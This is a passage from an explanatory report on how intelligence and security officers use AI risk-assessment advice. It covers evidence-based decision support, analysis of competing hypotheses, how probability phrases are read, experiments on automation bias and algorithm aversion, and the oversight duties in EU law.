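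Miller accepts that this approach takes more work, and that people who ignore a system's explanations may ignore its evidence too. He recommends it for important decisions that are fairly rare and leave time to think, which would exclude most screening of travellers. The approach also would not settle how to value the losses. Miller compared five kinds of decision support, including his own, and concluded that none of them helps determine what the people affected value.

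#### Two tests with conflicting results

Miller's paper was a proposal without an experiment. Researchers published two tests in 2024, both with members of the public recruited online.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that their model was right about six and wrong about six. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence behind it. Another saw evidence for and against each of the three prices, but not the model's answer.

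| | Saw the model's answer | Saw evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.267 |

People who saw evidence on all three prices did slightly better overall and took no longer. However, this result depends on a model that was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, those who saw its answer would wrongly accept or reject it in about 23% of cases, compared with 27% for those who saw only the evidence. On these figures, withholding the answer helps only if the model is right less than about 76% of the time. This estimate is rough because people might behave differently with a better model, but it suggests that a service should measure its system's accuracy before choosing how to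 present its advice.

Evidence can also mislead people. In a smaller follow-up, the evidence about one house pointed strongly to the wrong price, and everyone in the group that saw evidence on all three prices chose that wrong price.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from Miller's approach. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. People without help had an average Brier score of 0.200 (lower is better), and those who saw only a recommendation scored 0.173. Those using Miller's approach, who could click buttons to open the evidence for and against, scored 0.230, the worst of the five groups. However, the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and each person made only four estimates.

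Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened the evidence in every round, a risk Miller had foreseen. Busy officers might be just as reluctant to open it, although they would have much more at stake than the participants, who could earn a bonus of up to £6.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Le and colleagues had no group working without AI, so they could not show that evidence is better than no help. Kornowicz had such a group, but his model was not significantly better than the unaided participants, which left little room for improvement. The 2025 study of clinicians tested a related idea on professionals, and showing them information without recommendations also brought no clear gain.

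#### How evidence adds up

Le and colleagues measured evidence with a standard formula:

*weight of evidence = log [chance of seeing this evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the explanation is false]*

A positive weight supports the explanation and a negative one counts against it. Adding the weights is the same as multiplying the ratios. L's 2% chance of being a real threat means odds of 1 to 49. Suppose three new reports arrive, each twice as likely if he is a threat as if he is harmless. The odds become 8 to 49, a chance of 14%. This is above the 12.9% threshold, so the officer should intervene.

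But if two of the reports repeat the same rumour, they should count as one. The odds are then 4 to 49, a chance of about 7.5%, and monitoring is still the best choice. The model Le and colleagues used assumes that pieces of evidence are independent. That assumption may do little harm with houses, but it could be a serious mistake with informants who talk to each other.

#### Analysis of competing hypotheses

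Intelligence analysts already have a manual version of hypothesis-based support. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH) to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The US government's 2009 tradecraft primer and a 2013 handbook from Britain's Ministry of Defence both include the technique.

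Unlike Miller's proposal, ACH has been tested on working intelligence analysts, with disappointing results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just trained in ACH with colleagues who had not. The ACH group was slightly less accurate in judging the probabilities of several hypotheses, and its probabilities were less coherent, meaning less consistent with one another.

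In a further analysis of the same experiment, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that analysts using ACH were less likely to take account of the base rate. They also point out that the technique can depart from the correct calculation when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. Terrorism leads are an extreme case. After the three new reports about L., "planning an attack" might have the least evidence against it in the grid, even though there would still be an 86% chance that he was harmless.

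*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) later tested the technique with evidence of doubtful reliability and again found no support for the claim that it improves probability judgements. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) add in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that marking the evidence item by item discourages analysts from noticing when several items depend on one another, as with the repeated rumour.

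These findings weaken the case for rewarding alternatives on a tradecraft scorecard, if the aim is more accurate conclusions. They do not refute Miller, because a system could calculate the base rate and the weights for the officer instead of leaving her to fill in a grid. ACH may also have benefits that tests of probability judgement do not measure, such as a clear record of what the analyst considered.

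### "Almost no chance" and 2%

All these calculations assume that an officer who is told the chance is 2% understands it as 2%. Intelligence reports often use words instead of numbers, and readers interpret the same words differently. In an experiment from the 1970s, 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports put percentages on phrases such as "highly unlikely", and their figures for some phrases differed widely.

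Directive 203 now defines such phrases for American analysts, but the defined range can still be too wide for the decision. "Almost no chance", for example, covers 1% to 5%. If the only options were to close the lead or intervene, the threshold would be 4%, so closing would be the better choice in L.'s case at 2% and intervening would be better at 4.5%, but an analyst would use the same phrase for both. The phrase also sounds like a reason to close the lead, although monitoring is the better choice at both figures.

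*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reviews research on how AI systems should express uncertainty to analysts. Its most relevant example is a 2025 study by Dhami, Witt and De Werd, which compared phrases with visual displays of probability in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences between phrases than between visual displays, but were inconsistent with every format. The study is relevant because it tested intelligence analysts, but it does not show whether plain numbers would work better.

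The choice of words may matter more when the adviser is a chatbot. Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2017 study in which the effect of first-person statements such as "I am certain", compared with impersonal ones such as "It is uncertain", depended on the speaker's expertise. An officer might therefore give a chatbot's "I am certain" more weight if she thinks of it as an expert. They also cite a 2023 study in which novices who were shown the uncertainty in a model's predictions said they slowed down and thought more analytically. It is less clear whether experienced analysts would react the same way. Dreslin and Baweja planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories about this, but had not begun the interviews when they published their report in July 2025.

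Numbers can also mislead, because "2%" looks precise even if it rests on one shopkeeper's report. A range would show the uncertainty, and how narrow it needs to be depends on the thresholds. If the system could only estimate L.'s chance of being a real threat as between 1% and 10%, monitoring would still be the best action throughout that range. If the range were 5% to 25%, the officer would have a good reason to find out more before choosing between monitoring and intervening.

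## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

An officer who sees "2%" on her screen has to decide whether to believe it. A service that leaves the final decision to a person relies on that person to notice when the system is wrong, and reviewers can fail at this in two opposite ways.

*Automation bias* means relying on a system's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an officer to act on wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, for example by detaining a harmless traveller because the system flagged him. It can also lead the officer to miss a real threat because the system did not flag it, which is an error of omission. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

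Automation bias and aversion to automated systems have both contributed to deaths in military operations. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries killed three people. An automated aid had made an error, and the organisation habitually left the system on its automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives the USS Vincennes as an example of aversion. In 1988 the ship shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected correct output from the combat system. The delay in the Manchester file review was a different problem, because MI5 staff had not yet decided whether to accept the flag.

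### Why agreement is a poor measure

How often officers agree with the system is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor measure of whether they catch its errors. In an invented example, two teams each review the same 200 test leads and must either investigate or close each one. The system's advice is right on 160 leads and wrong on 40.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
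| Right advice followed | 150 of 160 (94%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| Wrong advice overridden | 30 of 40 (75%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Correct decisions | 180 of 200 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

An *override* is a human decision that goes against the system's recommendation. Each team made 40 overrides. Team A's mostly corrected errors, so the team scored higher than the 80% the system would have scored alone. Team B overrode the system only when the system was right, so the service would have been better off without Team B's review. A manager who looked only at how often each team agreed with the system could not tell the two teams apart.

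Evaluators therefore need both the share of right advice that officers follow and the share of wrong advice that they override. They should calculate the second share separately for advice to investigate and advice to close. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 leads, the system wrongly advised investigating 52 harmless people and wrongly advised closing two real threats. An officer who caught 39 of the 52 and neither of the two would have overridden 72% of the wrong advice but missed both threats. She would have had little reason to suspect a problem, because 938 of the 940 recommendations to close were right.

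Even these shares can mislead, because an officer who follows correct advice might have made the same decision without it. To measure the advice's influence, evaluators can ask officers for an answer before and after showing them the advice. *Switching* means changing the first answer after seeing the advice, and it is informative only when the advice contradicts that answer. Switching can be good or bad, and someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the system well.

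### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn used switching in the largest experiment on this question in a security setting. In 2022 they surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten test rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

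People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Switching after AI advice varied with a person's background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% and then fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. On their account, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

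This may be right, but the evidence is limited. The differences are only a few percentage points, and few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. More importantly, the analysis counted all switching together, whether the advice was right or wrong. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that experts resisted more bad advice, ignored more good advice, or both.

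Most participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would average 2.5. Following advice that is right half the time would therefore barely reduce their accuracy, but it could do more harm to an experienced investigator's accuracy.

Describing the AI as extensively tested made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch their answers. A service should therefore not assume that officers who are given a system's test results will adjust their reliance on it to match.

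### The West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The clearest result comes from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and trust in AI.

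The true difference between cadets and the public may be larger, because wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right. Cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds and the public scored 52%, so cadets probably had more chances to be misled, yet they were misled less often.

Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's description. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether AI or human, was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference for the matched members of the public.

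The study reports no such advantage for algorithm aversion, with rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are hard to accept because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those. Taken literally, they mean that both groups rejected about nine in ten pieces of good advice. More likely, the count includes people who were already right and kept their answer when the advice agreed with it. If so, the study does not show how averse either group was.

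The comparison also cannot show why cadets resisted wrong advice better. West Point teaches its students about AI, and the study suggests that this training may have helped. But nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and cadets differ from the public in many other ways. They all attend an American military academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They took the test three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

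Cadets are also not intelligence officers. They spent seconds on each aircraft and had a guide showing what to look for. No such guide exists for a suspect like Khuram Butt. Neither aircraft experiment could measure errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to notice something the system had failed to flag.

### Advice that was no better than chance

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on bad advice much more. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online, and reminded the participants that a mistake could kill children.

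In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants at the start that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random.

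| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Nearly everyone kept their answer when the robot agreed with it, but most people changed their answer when the robot disagreed. The online group's final answers were less accurate than chance.

The robot's appearance made little difference. People switched their answers in 68% of cases when a humanoid robot disagreed and in 65% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. A service would therefore gain little protection by making its system look less human. Participants' confidence mattered more. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched.

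The experiment does not show that two-thirds of officers would abandon a correct judgement because a computer disagreed. Participants were trying to remember a symbol that had flashed past, and they could reasonably think that a machine might remember it better. They never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not find out that the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and recommend repeating the work with soldiers, police or emergency medical staff.

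The lack of feedback is realistic, though. An officer who rarely learns how closed leads turned out could keep trusting a useless system for much the same reason the participants did.

Holbrook and colleagues also had no human adviser for comparison, so people might have deferred just as much to a human. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tested this with 295 people recruited online in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. Participants judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. They were given advice that was said to come from either AI or people, and it was right for half the faces.

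Participants' answers matched the advice on 48.4 of the 80 faces when it came from AI and 46.9 when it came from people, which is not a significant difference. They agreed with the advice on about 13 more faces out of 40 when it was right than when it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used the advice strategically.

That conclusion looks too generous. The figures imply that participants agreed with correct advice on about 30 of 40 faces and with wrong advice on about 17. In an earlier study, people without advice judged these faces correctly about 72% of the time. At that rate, participants relying on their own judgment would have agreed with correct advice on about 29 faces and with wrong advice on about 11. On this rough comparison, correct advice added about one correct answer, while wrong advice led to about six more errors. The exact numbers are uncertain because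 the comparison is between different groups of people, and because the researchers chose faces that people in the earlier study had judged with a certain range of accuracy.

Among people who received AI advice, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. There was no such link with trust in other people among those who received human advice. An officer who is enthusiastic about AI may therefore be a poor choice of reviewer. However, the study measured attitudes and did not change them, so something else could explain the link.

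Pearson and colleagues also cite evidence from experts whose work is closer to threat assessment. Police fingerprint systems produce a ranked list of possible matches for an examiner to check. Examiners wrongly accept more candidates near the top of the list and wrongly reject more true matches further down. An officer working from a ranked list of leads could make the same mistakes.

### Advice that is usually right

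About half of the advice in these experiments was wrong. No service would knowingly buy a system that inaccurate, and people may behave differently with a better one, because a reliable system gives them little reason to stay alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

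A more accurate system can be safer even if officers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system is wrong on 200 leads in 1,000 and officers catch 60% of its errors, while another is wrong on 20 in 1,000 and they catch 20%. They would miss 80 errors from the first system and 16 from the second. But a service that tested its officers on the first system would badly overestimate the share of errors they would catch with the second. Evaluators should test reviewers with errors about as rare as they expect in real use, even though this takes many more cases.

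Reviewers can also learn a system's errors. In experiments described in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with an AI that made a systematic mistake kept making it after the AI's help ended. They even showed the same bias when judging ambiguous images. If a threat-assessment system consistently overrated people who had travelled to one country, officers might keep doing so after the supplier had fixed the fault. They would then be less likely to notice if the fault returned.

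### Three ways of using a model

Averages can hide large differences between users. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) asked 26 teams of three to forecast economic, political and business events. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 could use one of four language models. The questions came from Polymarket, where people bet real money on future events, and were settled between November 2025 and January 2026.

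Ming sorted the AI users into three groups by how they had worked. "Automators" mostly adopted the model's answer. "Validators" made a guess and used the model to check it. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with the model, exploring what might make the forecast wrong while the model supplied data. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 25.

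| | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone | – | 5.5 |
| Betting market | – | 3.5 |

Most of the 42 people with AI did worse than the models alone, and Validators did worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. An evaluator who saw only the group's average, about 13.6, would miss this and think that the models had helped a little.

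The Validators' result is the most relevant to a security service, because an officer who forms a view and then consults the system works in much the same way. Ming's notes suggest that the Validators used the model to strengthen their reasoning rather than challenge it. If officers do the same, a review may make them more confident in a bad decision.

But the study is a small pilot, with only nine Validators, so their score could be anywhere from about 21 to 43. Ming assigned the styles afterwards, and the Cyborgs also scored higher on intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing other people's perspectives, so telling an officer to work like a Cyborg might not make her forecast like one. Some details are also odd. Automators supposedly adopted the model's answers but had nearly twice the models' average error, and Ming had to exclude one participant with a negative Brier score, which is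 impossible. The paper says that Cyborgs matched or beat the market, but their average of 3.8 was slightly worse than the market's 3.5.

Despite this result, evaluators still have good reason to record officers' first opinions before the advice appears. Doing so lets them measure switching, and it may also help officers think for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues similarly suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance, though its participants were planning healthy meals rather than assessing threats.

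Ming also tried a model that asked questions and refused to give answers, with a separate group of 30 people. The share of people who worked like Cyborgs rose from 21% to 30%, but those who would otherwise have copied the model did no better than people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10. Busy officers would probably stop using such a system.

### Security professionals

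Larger simulations have involved security professionals but did not test whether they catch a system's errors. Christopher Whyte, a homeland security researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, gave almost 700 security and emergency professionals a scenario in which a foreign government interfered in an election. According to the university's Wilder School, one group faced human hackers, another faced hackers with some help from AI, and a third was told that an AI program was directing the whole attack.

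People in the third group hesitated more, doubted their training and asked for more intelligence. A small number of them, who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession, instead took risks and acted against their training. Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, reports that training and education did little to restrain them. The journal abstract describes the participants as decision-makers from across the United States, but the university says that they came from the US, Germany, the UK and Slovenia.

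The AI in this scenario was the attacker, so the hesitation was not algorithm aversion. A later pair of simulations was more relevant. According to a VCU Wilder School summary, Whyte compared military and policy professionals who had no AI, an AI support tool, or an AI with authority to make decisions. The professionals hesitated and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge, but with the support tool they behaved much as people usually do in a crisis. That is mildly reassuring about advisory systems, but people can behave normally and still accept wrong advice.

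Aversion may also depend on what the advice is about. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants who received a robot's advice often questioned its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another thought it was useful for intelligence but not for advice. An officer might likewise accept a system's estimate that a suspect is dangerous but reject its recommendation to detain him.

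The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* describes the most directly relevant experiment, a master's dissertation at Brunel University. The experiment asks current and former police and intelligence staff to assess a fictional terrorism suspect. Three screens describe his online searches, finances, associates, travel and purchases. Each item looks suspicious but has a plausible innocent explanation. A control group sees only this information, while four other groups also see a simulated AI risk score, the model's stated accuracy and a suggested action. Participants then explain their reasoning, and the study examines how personally responsible they feel for the decision.

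The student wanted at least 120 participants, about 24 per group, and was due to finish in September 2026. No results appear to be public yet.

The design should show whether advice changes what practitioners do, but it cannot show whether they catch errors, because the case is deliberately ambiguous and has no correct answer. If more people recommend intervening after a high score, they may be showing automation bias or making sensible use of new information. The groups are also small, so a comparison between two groups of 24 could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to 68% in the share who recommend intervening. Combining the four AI groups would help detect smaller effects.

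The University of Portsmouth announced £60,000 for another project, at an earlier stage, to review the evidence and run realistic simulations of security decisions (*Research explores how humans and AI can work together as effective teams*, 2026).

### What the law expects of reviewers

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the companies that supply high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. The Brunel project description overstates the human operator's role by stating that the Act places full legal accountability on the operator.

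Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include some that police use to assess the risk of offending and some that border authorities use to assess whether a traveller poses a security risk.

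These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some uses, including policing and border control, and to August 2028 for others. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover an intelligence service's own tool for ranking leads, even in an EU country.

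Military AI has separate, weaker rules. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a political declaration that the US State Department published in 2023 and that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration urges states to train personnel well enough to understand a system's capabilities and limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding and does not cover police or border work.

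All these texts treat awareness and training as a remedy. The cadets' results are consistent with that but do not establish it. A service could comply with Article 14 and still have reviewers who miss most of the system's errors, because the article requires that people be able to override the system but sets no minimum for how many errors they catch.

Under the EU's rules on airline passenger data, national passenger information units compare travellers' details with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A person must review every match before the unit passes it on. In June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that reviewers need clear, objective and uniform criteria for these reviews. It also ruled out machine learning that can change the assessment process or its criteria without human intervention,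 partly because reviewers might then be unable to work out why the system had picked someone. If the review and the automated result conflict, the authorities should favour the review.

The judgment also includes a rare figure from real security work. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that the automated process had been wrong about at least five of every six people it identified.

These reviewers clearly checked the system's output rather than just approving it, as the laboratory experiments suggest they might have. They probably had an advantage over the participants in those experiments. Someone checking a passenger match can consult other records, and a different date of birth may rule the match out. Holbrook's participants could compare the robot's opinion only with a fading memory. An officer reviewing a risk score for an ambiguous suspect may be more like Holbrook's participants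 than like the passenger reviewers.

The rejection rate does not measure the reviewers' accuracy, because a unit that dismissed every match would have an even higher rate. It also does not show how many dangerous travellers the reviewers wrongly cleared or how many the system never flagged. A unit could estimate how many its reviewers wrongly clear by planting invented threats in the queue and counting how many they dismiss.
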